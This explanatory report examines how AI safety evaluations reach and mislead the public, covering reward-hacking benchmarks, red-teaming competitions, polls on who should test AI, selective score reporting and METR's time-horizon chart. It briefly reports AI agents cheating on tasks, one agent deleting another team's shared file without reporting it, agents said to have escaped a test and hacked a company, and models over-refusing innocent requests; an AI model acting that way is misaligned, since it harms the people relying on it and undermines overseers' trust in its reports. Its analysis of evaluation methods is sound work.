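# Public trust in AI safety evaluations, and how safety claims mislead non-experts

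## What is an AI safety evaluation, and who reads the results?

An AI safety evaluation is a test or investigation to find out whether an AI system can cause harm, or how often it does. Developers, the companies that build AI models, run many of these evaluations, and government institutes, universities and specialist testing firms run others. The results matter to many people who will never run an evaluation, including customers choosing a chatbot, employers, journalists, insurers and legislators. Few of them can check the work, so they have to decide how much to believe based on a percentage, a ranking or a headline.

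A typical result from December 2026 comes from the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public website of test results launched by Gray Swan, an AI safety and security firm. One of its 17 tests covers reward hacking, in which an AI agent (a model that carries out multi-step tasks using software tools) cheats to complete a task instead of doing it properly. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) explains that testers run each model through 25 scenarios in 11 software environments and repeat every variant five times. In one scenario, the agent had to free up space in a file store that several teams shared. It deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using, then finished without filing a report. A model's score is the share of runs in which it cheated, averaged over the 25 scenarios. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 0.8%, and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash scored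 62.8%.

The American news site TechCrunch reported the figures, the German magazine t3n cited TechCrunch, and the Austrian newspaper Heute cited t3n. Heute's *Diese KI-Modelle tricksen am häufigsten* ("These AI models cheat most often") told general readers that Gemini 3.8 Flash and xAI's Grok 4.7, at 50.9%, resort to unfair tricks in more than half of all tasks. The numbers reached Heute unchanged, but "all tasks" had replaced 25 scenarios written by Gray Swan's researchers, and nobody can tell from those 25 how often an agent would cheat on a reader's own work. Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores* kept the 25 scenarios in its text but promised readers "the most honest" models in its headline, although cheating on a task is different from lying to a person.

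### Four kinds of evaluation

The reward-hacking test is a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks or questions with a scoring rule, which testers use to compare models. In a simpler benchmark, testers give the model harmful requests and count how often it responds harmlessly. Anthropic's *Claude 4.1 System Card* put this rate at 98.76%, plus or minus 0.29 points, for Claude Opus 4.1, based on single replies to single requests in English. A model could reach 100% by refusing everything, so testers also count how often it refuses innocent requests on sensitive subjects. When a later model, Claude Opus 4.5, reached 99.78% on harmful requests, the commentary *Claude Opus 4.5 Model Card, Alignment and Safety* called that test saturated, meaning too close to its ceiling to be informative, and turned to the innocent requests instead. The new model did worse on these, refusing 0.23% compared with 0.13%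 for Opus 4.1. A later section discusses construct validity, the problem of whether any such set of questions measures what people mean by "safe".

In red-teaming, people attack the system to try to make it misbehave. Gray Swan runs public red-teaming competitions with cash prizes. In its November 2026 competition, 4,508 participants sent 5.7 million messages to 26 models and broke through the safeguards 157,308 times, or in 2.8% of attempts. That average is a poor guide to what any one attacker can do. Participants sent an average of over 1,200 messages each, and if every message had a 2.8% chance of working, almost anyone who sent that many would have succeeded at least once. Only 1,179 participants, about a quarter, ever did. Success must have depended heavily on who was attacking and how long they kept trying.

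Dangerous-capability tests measure whether a model has knowledge or skills that would help someone do serious damage, for instance with a pathogen or a cyberattack. *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) quotes several from OpenAI's latest documentation. For one of them, Bio-Probe, OpenAI collected 21 unpublished experimental results from seven academics and had the model estimate the probability that the experiment would support each hypothesis. In another, an outside firm, Sequitur Research, measured how much of a simulated laboratory workflow GPT-6.2 Astra could carry out alone. The task was to modify the DNA of three harmless stand-in organisms and then design checks on the result. A high score on these tests is worrying, so readers have to interpret it in the opposite way from the 98.76% score on harmful requests, where higher is better.

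The remaining kind of evaluation studies what people manage to do with the product. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, Mowshowitz quotes such a study from Anthropic's documentation for Claude Mythos 5.2. Teams worked on a scenario about either bacteriophages (viruses that infect bacteria) or rare earths. Thirteen of 16 participants in the bacteriophage scenario, and 14 of 16 in the other, said they could not have finished within 16 hours without the model. Graders estimated that reproducing the submissions without it would take 15 working days. Yet no report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and Anthropic found the model a poor judge of how novel its own ideas were. The participants' and graders' claims about time are opinions about how the work would have gone without the model. Comparing the teams with a group that worked without it would measure the difference directly.

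### What a model can do, what it tends to do, and what surrounds it

Bio-Probe tests capability, or what the model can do when a tester tries to get the best out of it, while the reward-hacking test looks at tendency, or what the model does when it could cheat but nobody has asked it to. Developers separate the two in their own reports. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) lists capability tests under biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026) has a part on alignment (whether a model behaves as its makers intend), with headings such as "Obeying Restrictions", "Respecting Warnings" and "Avoiding Deceptive Interactions with Users".

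Capabilities and tendencies also require different evidence. One success is enough to establish a capability, while a failure may only mean that the tester did not try hard enough. A tendency is a rate that holds for the situations the tester chose. A very capable model may rarely misbehave, and a weak one may cheat constantly with little effect, so "model A is safer than model B" doesn't tell readers whether capability or tendency was measured.

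It also matters whether the testers evaluated a model or a product. A model is the trained program itself. A product is the model together with its safeguards, such as filters that block certain requests, limits on who may use it, and restrictions on which files and websites it can reach. OpenAI's *GPT-5.1-Codex-Max System Card* makes this distinction explicitly. It lists safety training against harmful tasks as a model-level measure, and lists confining the agent to a sealed-off workspace and controlling its network access as product-level measures.

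Testing a model with or without its safeguards can change the result. Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 4.8 was somewhat more capable than its predecessor on most cybersecurity tests without safeguards, and about equal with them. Mowshowitz explains that Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 are the same underlying model, but Mythos has looser safeguards, mainly in biology and cybersecurity. A capability score for the model without safeguards therefore applies to both, but a score for how often users get dangerous help may not. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) argue that tests of isolated models cannot establish whether a developer's safety claims are true, because risk arises from software, hardware and a company's governance together, and harm can occur even when a company never releases a model to outsiders.

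### Who runs the tests, who pays, and where the results appear

Most public data on model safety comes from developers' own testing, according to iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*. The main source is the system card, which a developer publishes with a model to report its tests, risks and safeguards. System cards are long. In the GPT-6.2 card, published on 17 November 2026, biological capabilities alone take up pages 7 to 22. The summaries are easier to read but often leave out the numbers. In its card for Claude Opus 5, for example, Anthropic writes of "high harmless response rates" and of refusals of innocent requests "among the lowest" of any recent model. Developers also publish results in blog posts and launch announcements. Government bodies such as the UK's AI Security Institute publish their own reports, and testing firms publish rankings.

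Few people outside the field read a whole system card. Bloggers do some of the reading for them. Turner and Mowshowitz both published notes on the GPT-6.2 card on 21 November, four days after it came out. Mowshowitz says in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026) that he did his best to skip whatever looked as expected.

Third-party assessment means testing or auditing by someone other than the developer, and its funding varies. Partnership on AI's *Strengthening the AI Assurance Ecosystem* distinguishes firms that test for a fee from independent researchers in universities and civil society. Gray Swan does not fit neatly into either group. In its launch announcement, Gray Swan (2026) says it pays for its public evaluations itself, keeps full editorial control and has a published conflict-of-interest policy. It also runs private evaluations for AI labs, and built 12 of the 17 benchmarks with the chipmaker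 NVIDIA, whose models appear in the rankings.

"Independent" can thus describe quite different arrangements. Brundage and colleagues report that most outside assessments rely on public information and publicly available products. When a developer gives assessors more access than the public has, it usually does so under a one-off contract whose terms the public rarely sees, and it can substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of the work. They propose graded levels of assurance for audits, so that readers know how much an auditor had to take on the company's word.

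### Trust and trustworthiness

A person who cannot check a test has to trust somebody, and the philosopher Onora O'Neill distinguishes that trust from trustworthiness. "Trust is the response. Trustworthiness is what we have to judge," she said in *What would it really take to 'rebuild trust'?*, a talk at the Houses of Parliament. Readers of a safety claim therefore have to judge whether the person or organisation making it is honest, competent and reliable, the three qualities she names in the British Academy's *Trust Trustworthiness Transparency*. They have to judge these qualities in specific matters. Only then can people "place and refuse trust intelligently", she writes in a passage that appears in REF's *O'Neill 1*, a summary of her work for Britain's research assessment. For example, a developer may be honest about its tests but lack the biologists to run them well.

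On this view, more trust is not an improvement in itself. Partnership on AI cites a 2025 survey in which only 17% of Americans expected AI to have a positive impact on the United States over the next 20 years, and treats this as part of a "trust gap" to close. But whether 17% is too low depends on how AI turns out, and the survey measured only people's expectations.

Trust is calibrated when it rises and falls with the reliability of the trusted system or source. It is misplaced when it is higher or lower than the evidence warrants. Someone who gives an agent access to a shared file store after reading only that its developer "takes safety seriously" trusts it too much. Someone who concludes from the 62.8% figure that every AI agent cheats trusts agents too little, since another agent cheated in 0.8% of runs of the same test.

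### Choosing between experts one cannot check

Calibration is hardest when the experts disagree, say when a developer calls its model's risk low and an outside critic calls it unacceptable. Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, calls this the novice/2-expert problem: how can a layperson, while remaining a layperson, be justified in believing one expert over another? The philosopher John Hardwig had described a layperson's reliance on experts as necessarily blind. Goldman replies that a novice who lacks the expert's reasons for a conclusion may still have reasons to think that one expert's are better than the other's. He lists five places to look for them:

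- the arguments the experts give for their own views and against their rivals';
- agreement from other experts;
- appraisals of the experts by people qualified to judge them, including formal credentials;
- the experts' interests and biases;
- their past track records.

Experts' arguments are of limited help to novices, because much of an expert's case rests on statements only experts can assess. But a novice can observe how a debate goes. If one side answers every objection and the other never does, that is some evidence that the first side has greater expertise. Goldman is wary of giving weight to quick and fluent answers, because a well-coached speaker can produce them without knowing more.

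Goldman uses probability to show when agreement between sources adds no evidence, even though agreement seems like the safest sign to rely on. Evidence supports a claim to the extent that it is more probable if the claim is true than if it is false. Suppose a tester endorses 80% of true safety claims and 20% of false ones. Her endorsement then multiplies the odds that a claim is true by 80/20, or 4. A second tester with the same accuracy, working independently, multiplies them by 4 again, for a total of 16. But if the second tester merely repeats the first, his agreement is certain whether the claim is true or false, so the total stays at 4. Even if he repeats her only 40% of the time, he adds nothing as long as he is equally likely to do so when she is wrong as when she is right. A reader who sees the 62.8% figure in TechCrunch, t3n, Heute and iAfrica has seen one measurement four times.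 Credentials and ratings have a similar weakness, since Goldman counts them as indirect forms of agreement.

Interests are often easier to find out. Goldman cites a 1999 study of published research on new cancer drugs, which found that 38% of studies sponsored by nonprofits reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those sponsored by drug companies. Some of that gap might come from companies choosing to study their more promising drugs, but a novice would be unwise to ignore it. Developers reporting on their own models have an obvious interest in good results. A firm that sells safety testing gains when buyers think models are dangerous, so it can have the opposite incentive. Goldman also warns of biases shared by an entire field, as when researchers competing for funds habitually overstate the strength of their evidence to outsiders. A novice can hardly detect these biases, since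 the other experts she might ask share them.

Goldman thinks track records may be the best source of evidence about experts, because anyone may later be able to answer a question that only experts can answer today. Few people in 2000 could say whether there would be a solar eclipse over Santa Fe on 22 April 2130, but anyone there on that day can look up and check. Some AI safety claims will be tested in a similar way, such as a claim that safeguards will hold against attackers. Others can barely be tested like this, such as Anthropic's judgment that catastrophic risk from a model "remains low". A year without a catastrophe is what one would expect if the company were right, but quite possibly also if the risk were several times higher than it thought.

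Some philosophers later objected that the five signs cannot solve the novice's problem, because she lacks the expertise to apply them well. To judge how far a developer's bias should lower her trust in its test, she would need to know how much the method allowed bias to affect the result. These philosophers would give up on solving the novice's problem and study the conditions in which people come to trust experts.

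## Whom does the public trust to judge whether AI is safe?

Laypeople may struggle to choose between experts, but they have preferences, which pollsters have asked about many times since 2025, mostly in the United States. Large majorities of Americans want someone other than the developer to check AI models before release, and few trust the companies. Americans agree much less on who should do the checking, and their answers depend on which options the pollster lists.

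### Testers, rule-makers and overseers

Gallup and the Special Competitive Studies Project, a think tank concerned with American competitiveness in AI, surveyed US adults in 2025. Vigers and Lall, in *Americans Prioritize AI Safety and Data Security*, report that 72% wanted independent experts to run safety tests before release, 48% wanted the government to, and 37% wanted each company to. These shares add up to 157%, so respondents could evidently choose more than one tester, and some who chose independent experts must also have chosen the government or the companies. The 72% figure therefore doesn't show that those respondents opposed developers testing their own models.

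People were less willing to let each company write its own rules. Only 16% supported this, compared with 54% who wanted the government to write the rules and 53% who wanted companies to agree on a shared set. Perhaps people object less to a company testing its own model than to it deciding alone what counts as safe.

"Independent experts" could mean a university laboratory or a firm that works for AI labs, such as Gray Swan. *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025) is more specific. The firm Bryson Gillette surveyed 2,000 US adults online in autumn 2025 for the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns for limits on advanced AI. The sources people trusted for guidance on AI safety included AI researchers at universities and non-profits, international bodies and independent technology journalists, while one in five people trusted nobody.

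Companies did best among the people who knew least about AI, as measured by the institute's 16-point quiz on what AI can already do. The 15% of respondents with the lowest scores trusted company executives and engineers as much as university researchers. But the quiz may have helped produce this pattern. It gave points for saying that AI can already deceive humans and act to prevent its own shutdown, so anyone who doubted such claims would score lower and also have less reason to distrust the companies. The low-scoring group was also small, at about 300 people.

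Oversight is a broader job than testing, and people preferred different bodies for it. *Ensuring the Consent of the Governed* (Sargent, Scott and Caridi-Doyle, 2026) surveyed a nationally representative sample of 2,000 US adults for the research organisation RAND. Respondents could choose a government (American or foreign), a private company, a partnership between government and business, a partnership of several countries, or no oversight at all. They preferred the two kinds of partnership, although they had earlier rated American dominance in AI as very important. The list did not include a body of independent experts, so anyone who wanted one had to choose something else, and a partnership may have seemed closest.

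When likely voters choose only between the federal government and AI companies, most choose the government. The AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) reports on an online survey of 1,007 likely voters, which the institute designed and ran itself on 10 and 11 June 2026. Of those surveyed, 62% wanted the federal government to set safety standards and evaluate whether companies meet them, while 24% wanted the companies to do both.

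### Distrust of the companies

In late September 2026, 45% of Americans had no trust at all in the leaders of AI companies, 29% had "not so much" and only 3% had a lot, according to the Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The poll surveyed 1,202 adults and had a margin of error of 3.5 points. The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough* reports that 73% of 1,277 adults in a Reuters/Ipsos poll ending on 20 September worried that AI companies had not gone far enough to prevent serious harm to society. Both polls followed a summer in which OpenAI's agents had escaped a test and hacked another company, so the results may reflect alarm at recent events as well as settled opinion. Gallup found that attitudes to AI were cooling anyway in 2026 after two years of improvement, especially among young adults.

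In June 2026, the polling company Verasight ran and paid for a survey of 1,690 adults that asked about the regulations AI companies had proposed for their own industry. *Americans want better AI safety guardrails* (2026) reports that 43% thought the proposals were primarily designed to benefit the companies, 9% thought they were primarily designed to protect the public, 15% saw both motives equally, and 33% did not know enough to say. The 43% were weighing the companies' interests, as Goldman advises novices to do.

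None of these pollsters reports asking whether people believe a company's test results, and distrust of executives does not show that they disbelieve them. Someone may think a chief executive is self-serving and still accept the refusal rate in the company's system card, because outsiders could repeat the test and expose a false figure. General trust in AI is even less relevant. TechSpot reports that in a Quinnipiac poll of 1,397 adults in March 2026, 76% trusted AI hardly ever or only sometimes. Many of them may have caught a chatbot inventing facts, which does not show whether they would trust a safety evaluation.

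### The government, the president and the parties

Americans trust the government more than the companies to judge whether AI is safe, but hardly because they are happy with how it handles AI. Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026) reports an AP-NORC poll, published in October, in which about 8 in 10 adults said it was extremely or very important for the government to ensure that AI stays under human control. Yet 67% disapproved of President Trump's performance on AI, and few thought either party had an advantage on the issue. People may object to the current president and still want his office to have this power.

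Verasight found the same preference in a general question about disputes over safety. Nearly half of respondents (49%) wanted the government to have the final say, 16% wanted the companies to, and 35% were unsure. Verasight then asked whom respondents trusted more to determine whether a new model was safe, in a particular dispute between the government and Anthropic. The government was chosen by 30% and Anthropic by 14%, while a majority (56%) said they were not familiar enough with the situation to have an opinion. Republicans favoured the government by 38% to 9%, the widest margin of any party group. Verasight's *What do Americans from both parties agree on?* (2026) has the heading that Americans trust the government "twice as much", which is right as a ratio but omits the majority who had no opinion.

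The 14% could reflect Anthropic's own reputation, the publicity around the dispute, or a low opinion of AI companies in general. Without an experiment on Anthropic's name, it is hard to know how much the name matters. Verasight did test the effect of a name on another question, about a proposal to make AI companies transfer half their stock to a publicly owned fund. It told a random part of the sample that Senator Bernie Sanders was behind the idea. Republican support was 59% without his name and 48% with it, and the random assignment means the name probably caused the drop.

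Democrats and Republicans barely differ in their support for independent review when the reviewers are not named. Verasight found that 91% of Democrats and 87% of Republicans favoured such review before release. They differ more on how much the government should do. In a survey by the Annenberg Public Policy Center, 77% of Democrats and 53% of Republicans said it had done too little to regulate AI. However, the AI Policy Institute's *AI Toplines* (2026), which gives the full wording of the June survey, shows that more Republicans (65%) than Democrats (56%) favoured having the government's own experts test AI for national security risks. Democrats may be reluctant to give the job to the Trump administration, but the sample contained only about 340 Republicans and a similar number of Democrats, so the nine-point gap could be chance.

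International oversight also divides the parties. In a Fox News poll of 1,002 registered voters in May 2026, 6 in 10 Democrats favoured coordinating with other countries, while 6 in 10 Republicans favoured acting independently. A government that tried to set up a multinational partnership would face partisan disagreement, although RAND's respondents may have liked such partnerships on average. An earlier Fox News poll found that 8 in 10 voters wanted a careful approach to AI, with little agreement on who should regulate it (Balara, 2025).

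### Other countries

Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* cites a survey of 23,216 adults in 30 countries, which the polling company Ipsos ran in March and April 2025. Only 31% of Americans trusted their government to regulate AI responsibly, the lowest share of any country surveyed. Trust was also low in Japan (32%), Hungary (33%) and Great Britain (39%). The average was 54%, and trust was highest in Southeast Asian countries, including Indonesia (76%) and Singapore (81%).

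The Pew Research Center asked a similar question that spring and got a different answer. In its survey, 44% of Americans trusted their government to regulate AI effectively and 47% did not. The two pollsters used different samples and different wording ("effectively" rather than "responsibly"), but the 13-point difference between their results shows that any single figure of this kind is weak evidence. Pew also asked people in 25 countries about foreign regulators. A median of 53% trusted the European Union, compared with 37% for the United States and 27% for China. Americans trusted the EU (43%) about as much as their own government, which fits RAND's finding that they are open to multinational oversight.

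These questions are about regulators, who may never test a model. The rankings also don't show where trust is misplaced. Singapore's 81% could reflect a competent government or an uncritical public, and distinguishing the two would require evidence about how well each government regulates AI.

### What a change of wording does

In the AI Policy Institute's survey, support for banning more powerful AI depended heavily on the alternative offered. Respondents considered a temporary ban on building AI systems more powerful than today's, which would last until researchers had shown that such systems would be safe. When the alternative was no regulation, 63% chose the ban, but only 21% did when the alternative was mandatory guardrails. Both questions described the ban in almost the same words, so a campaigner could quote either figure accurately and give a very different impression of what voters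 want. Support for banning local data centres also fell, from 57% to 38%, when the alternative changed from centres with no AI rules to centres with guardrails.

The institute concludes that support for federal oversight holds up when the question is reworded, because it ranged from 59% to 78% across eight questions. These results are good evidence that a majority supports oversight, but weaker evidence about wording, because the questions also described different policies. Testing by government experts drew 59% support, a formal review process 65%, and mandatory guardrails 78% when the only alternative was no regulation. The figures don't show how much of the 19-point range is due to the policy and how much to the phrasing.

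The AI Policy Institute also says that its central questions presented regulation "with the counterargument attached", but the full wording of the question that produced the 78% contains no counterargument. It offered guardrails that would prevent AI-made bioweapons and stop AI from evading human control, and mentioned no drawbacks. The question with the lowest support did include critics' objections that testing could slow American AI development and give the government too much influence over private companies.

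Question order may also matter. The institute says it used split samples for several topics, so that different people saw different wordings, but the toplines list no sub-sample sizes beside the questions on testing and review. If the same people answered those questions in a row, some of the agreement between their answers may come from wanting to be consistent.

### How much the support is worth

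Survey respondents can support a safety test without having to pay for it, wait longer for a product or decide what should happen when a model fails. Pollsters can partly correct for this by including a drawback or an objection in the question.

| Proposal | Survey | Cost or objection in the question | In favour | Against |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Companies must publish their safety-test results | Verasight | None | 89% | 11% |
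| Independent reviewers must examine the most powerful systems before release | Verasight | None | 89% | 11% |
| AI companies must meet independent safety standards | Quinnipiac University Poll | Slower AI development | 86% | 9% |
| Government keeps rules for AI safety and data security | Vigers and Lall | Slower AI development | 80% | 9% |
| Government creates a formal safety review before release | AI Policy Institute | Red tape, slower innovation, too much government control | 65% | 19% |
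| Government experts test models for national security risks | AI Policy Institute | Slower AI development, too much influence over companies | 59% | 23% |

Support falls as the number of objections increases, but the proposals and samples also differ, and the two least popular proposals both give the job to the government. Supporters outnumber opponents by more than two to one in every case. Most people probably do support these proposals, though probably fewer than the figures near 90% suggest.

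Verasight's 89% is also weakened by the fact that the published answers, from "strongly support" to "strongly oppose", add up to 100%, with no share for people who were unsure. Respondents often say they are unsure when they can. About a third of Verasight's respondents chose "not sure" on the industry's proposals and on who should have the final say. In a 2025 survey across all 50 US states, cited by Stanford HAI, 41% thought federal regulation of AI would not go far enough, 27% thought it would go too far, and more than a third were not sure.

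A burden on "AI development" is also abstract and falls on somebody else. Votes come closer to a real commitment. WSHU's *AI safety, data centers emerge as issues for voters, poll finds* (2026) quotes Quinnipiac analyst Tim Malloy as saying that 7 in 10 people, including voters from both parties, would be more likely to vote for a candidate who wants guardrails. But the question leaves out everything else voters consider, such as prices, immigration and the candidate's party.

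News reports can then misstate what people supported. Quinnipiac asked about "independent safety standards", but *AI Safety Measures Widely Backed by Most Americans, Poll Finds* (2026), a Bloomberg story reprinted by Claims Journal for insurance professionals, called them "independent safety benchmarks". A standard might require an outside audit or tighter security, whereas a benchmark only yields a score.

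Several sponsors of polls on this question have an interest in the answer. The questionnaire for *2025 Nationwide Online Generational Survey of (n2000) Adults* (2025), from the advocacy group Demand Progress, lists a question about dangerous uses of AI, such as nuclear and biological weapons and blackmail, directly before one on whether companies should have to prove their systems safe. If respondents saw the questions in that order, they had weapons in mind when they reached the second. The Hill's *Majority of Republicans support mandatory AI testing* (2026) describes a poll by another advocacy group, Americans for Responsible Innovation, in which 71% preferred mandatory testing, 17% voluntary testing by companies, and 12% neither.

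However, sponsorship cannot explain the whole pattern. Verasight, which was not campaigning for a law, found even higher Republican support for independent review, at 87%. In 2023 the AI Policy Institute paid the polling company YouGov to repeat some of the institute's questions word for word, and the results were close. The comparison is a useful check on whether the institute's online volunteers resemble other people, but not on whether the questions were slanted, because any slant in the wording would affect both surveys equally.

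The surveys also contradict each other on age. In the AI Policy Institute's sample, 41% of voters under 35 were more concerned than excited about AI, compared with 73% of those aged 65 and over. But Fortune reports that in the AP-NORC poll, people under 30 were more concerned than those aged 60 and over. The questions differed, since AP-NORC's respondents were judging the pace of AI development. Even so, neither poll alone is enough to conclude that young people are more trusting of AI or that older people are more worried about it.

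The largest gap in the evidence is that none of these pollsters reports asking whether people have ever seen or understood the result of a safety evaluation. The nearest evidence is indirect. In the Reuters/Ipsos poll, 69% said they had followed the news that AI companies were calling for a slowdown, but a person can follow that story without seeing a test result. The Future of Life Institute's quiz measured knowledge of what AI can do, not of how testers find out. In Verasight's survey, 56% had no opinion on one well-publicised safety dispute, though 89% wanted companies to publish their test results. To learn what people would do with those results, a pollster would have to show them one, such as the 98.76% harmless-response rate for Claude Opus 4.1, and ask what they think it means.

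## How does a test result reach the public?

Developers publish figures like the 98.76% harmless-response rate in system cards, but they introduce a model to the public in a launch announcement, which reporters use for their first stories. At each step, someone decides which results to pass on and how much to explain about the testing. Many of the scores that become well known this way measure what a model can do rather than how safe it is, but people still draw conclusions about safety from them.

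### What developers choose to show

*Unsteady Metrics and Benchmarking Cultures of AI Model Builders* (Baack, Buschek and Bohacek, 2026) counts 231 benchmarks in the launch announcements for 139 models that 11 developers released in 2025. Of these benchmarks, 63.2% appeared in only one developer's announcements, and 38.5% appeared in only one release.

To compare two models, a reader needs scores for both on the same test. For 63.2% of the tests in the study, only one developer had announced a score, so the reader depends on whatever rival scores that developer chose to print beside its own. The most popular test, the mathematics benchmark AIME 2025, appeared in only 46.8% of the announcements. If developers had picked their tests independently, two announcements chosen at random would both include AIME 2025 about 22% of the time (0.468 × 0.468).

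Developers also describe the same test in different ways. LiveCodeBench's makers present it as a coding test, but only 53.7% of the announcements Baack and colleagues examined for it did so. DeepSeek, Mistral and Z.ai sometimes listed it under reasoning, and xAI moved it from "Coding" to "Cost-efficient Intelligence". A reader who compares two companies' "reasoning" scores may be comparing a programming test with a science test.

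Developers can mislead the public by choosing which test results to announce, even when every number is accurate. Suppose two models are equally good overall, and each does better on 10 of 20 tests. If each developer announces only the 10 tests on which its model did better, both can present their model as the leader without reporting a false number.

Baack and colleagues conclude that announced benchmarks work more as "flexible narrative devices" than as standard measurements. Their counts fit that description but can't establish a motive, since a company that builds a coding model has an ordinary reason to report coding tests. Developers also sometimes report tests on which a competitor did better. OpenAI's September 2026 launch post, *GPT-6 Astra*, includes Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions on which Astra scored 57.2% and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 scored 65.0%. But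 that comparison appears only in the tables near the end, while the scores in the opening paragraph are 98%, 99.9% and 100%.

None of the 231 benchmarks addressed safety. Baack and colleagues excluded system cards, where developers usually report safety tests, so their finding covers only what developers advertise. OpenAI's post for Astra does include a table of six alignment results, but it gives scores for Anthropic's models on only one of them, and four are internal OpenAI tests, which outsiders cannot easily repeat.

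### Scores that change after the announcement

An announcement may also change after reporters have read it. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics*, compared archived copies of OpenAI's launch-day post. The post listed Astra's hallucination rate (how often it made false claims on an internal test) as 4.2% at 2:23 p.m., 2% at 5:20 p.m., and 4.2% again by the next evening. The score listed for Claude Fable 5.1 on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of very hard mathematics problems, fell from 87.8% to 78%, rose to 83%, and returned to 87.8% in a later version.

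OpenAI told Forlini that most evaluations vary by a few percentage points, depending on the exact version of the model, the software around it and the run. That variation may explain the fall in the hallucination rate from 4.2% to 2%, but readers can't tell without knowing how many questions the test had. With 200 questions, the fall would mean about four errors instead of eight, which could easily be chance. With 5,000, it would mean 100 errors instead of 210, a difference that would be hard to attribute to chance. Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, two Stanford researchers, told Forlini that the system card doesn't give the number of questions.

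They also raised the possibility of "benchmaxxing", or re-running a test under different conditions to get the highest score. Vincent Sunn Chen, who leads benchmark research at the company Snorkel AI, saw nothing unusual in late changes, because developers are still adjusting the model and the test setup in the days before a launch. Some of OpenAI's edits improved its rivals' scores, which counts against simple manipulation. But according to a disclaimer in the post, its scores are the maximum at any effort setting (how much computation the model may spend on a problem), so a customer who uses a lower setting may get worse results than announced.

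### Who speaks in the news

Journalists could correct for a developer's choices by asking outsiders what a score means, but Nielsen argues in *How news coverage, often uncritical, helps build up the AI hype* that they often don't. His 2024 essay for the Reuters Institute, a journalism research centre, draws on several older studies. In one, J. Scott Brennen and colleagues analysed British coverage of AI in 2018 and tied nearly 60% of articles to industry products, initiatives or announcements. People from industry made up 33% of the sources, almost twice the share from universities. A Canadian study found few critical voices in established news media, and Saba Rebecca Brause and colleagues found mostly positive evaluations of AI in a review of 30 published studies.

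A newer study, *Disappointment or hype?* (2026), seems to reach the opposite conclusion. In this content analysis, researchers used a fixed scheme to categorize AI coverage in three high-profile US daily newspapers. They found a mostly cautious tone, with more attention to everyday uses and present effects than to speculation about the future. Coverage was more positive when the only people discussing AI tools were their developers or vendors.

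These findings conflict less than they appear to, because industry can lead coverage without making it enthusiastic. A newspaper may write about a model because the developer has just launched it, and still quote three sceptics. The British figures cover who prompted the stories and who was quoted in them, while the American study measured tone. Its result for stories that relied only on the developer supports Nielsen's worry, but doesn't prove that adding an outside voice would change the tone. Reporters may rely on the company alone mainly for short product stories, which would be upbeat anyway.

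Researchers still disagree over whether coverage is "generally positive, even uncritical", as Nielsen puts it. Most of his evidence predates the boom in generative AI, and reporters may have become more careful since. Elite dailies may also have more time and specialist staff than the average outlet. In a study that Baack and colleagues cite, João Magalhães and Rik Smit closely read AI coverage in The New York Times, De Volkskrant and Folha de S.Paulo. They concluded that it did not necessarily fuel hype but did treat AI's impact as inevitable.

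However, a cautious article can still get a score wrong. *The Benchmark Trap* (Branford and Kraft, 2026) counts journalists among the users of benchmarks, because they draw on leaderboards and individual scores to report on AI progress, and so help to spread them. Whether readers learn what a score means then depends on how much of the test's method the article includes. Two well-known results from 2026 show what can be left out.

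### METR's time-horizon chart

METR is a non-profit of about 30 people in Berkeley, California, that tests AI models for dangerous abilities. It is best known for a chart showing that each new model can handle longer tasks than the last. According to *How do you measure an AI boom?* (2026), a New York Times article reprinted in The Star, no other data on AI has captured so much public attention, and investors study the chart as closely as researchers do.

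METR's researchers introduced the 50% time horizon in March 2025, in a paper now titled *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*. A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it typically takes people, that the model completes with a 50% success rate. The paper's earlier title, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, left out the word "Software", so anyone who read only the title could have thought the paper covered every kind of work.

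METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the calculation. METR pays skilled professionals to do tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and averages the times of those who succeed (for some tasks it has to rely on estimates instead). It then has an AI agent try each task six times. Finally, it fits a curve that predicts the agent's chance of success from the human time. The curve has roughly this form:

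P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^β)

Here t is the time a human takes to do a task, h is the time horizon, and β determines how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the chance of success is 50%. If h is four hours and β is 1, the model should succeed on 80% of one-hour tasks, 50% of four-hour tasks and 20% of 16-hour tasks.

### How people misread the chart

The hours in a four-hour horizon describe how difficult a task is for a person, and an AI agent that succeeds usually finishes several times faster. The most common mistake is to think that the figure means an AI can work alone for four hours, a reading METR explicitly rejects on its page.

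Readers can also miss the 50% threshold. The article in The Star never mentions it and says the chart tracks tasks that agents could complete "reliably", but few people would call a tool reliable if it failed half the time. In the example above, the model would reach 98% success only on tasks of about five minutes, and even that figure only illustrates the curve, because METR has too few tasks to measure such high success rates. The 50% rate is also an average, and success can vary widely between tasks of similar length. On tasks that took people between 90 minutes and three hours, an agent running OpenAI's GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

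About nine months after the paper came out, METR published a note in which one of the paper's main authors wrote that people were overreading the work and overstating its precision. METR had put the horizon of Claude Opus 4.5 at 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. He wrote that he had no idea whether the true figure was 3.5 or 6.5 hours. It therefore makes little sense to celebrate a model for beating another by 10%.

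The choice of curve adds further uncertainty. METR (2026) reported in a March note on its modelling assumptions that other reasonable curves would lower the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 35%. The task set then had only about 230 tasks, none longer than 30 hours.

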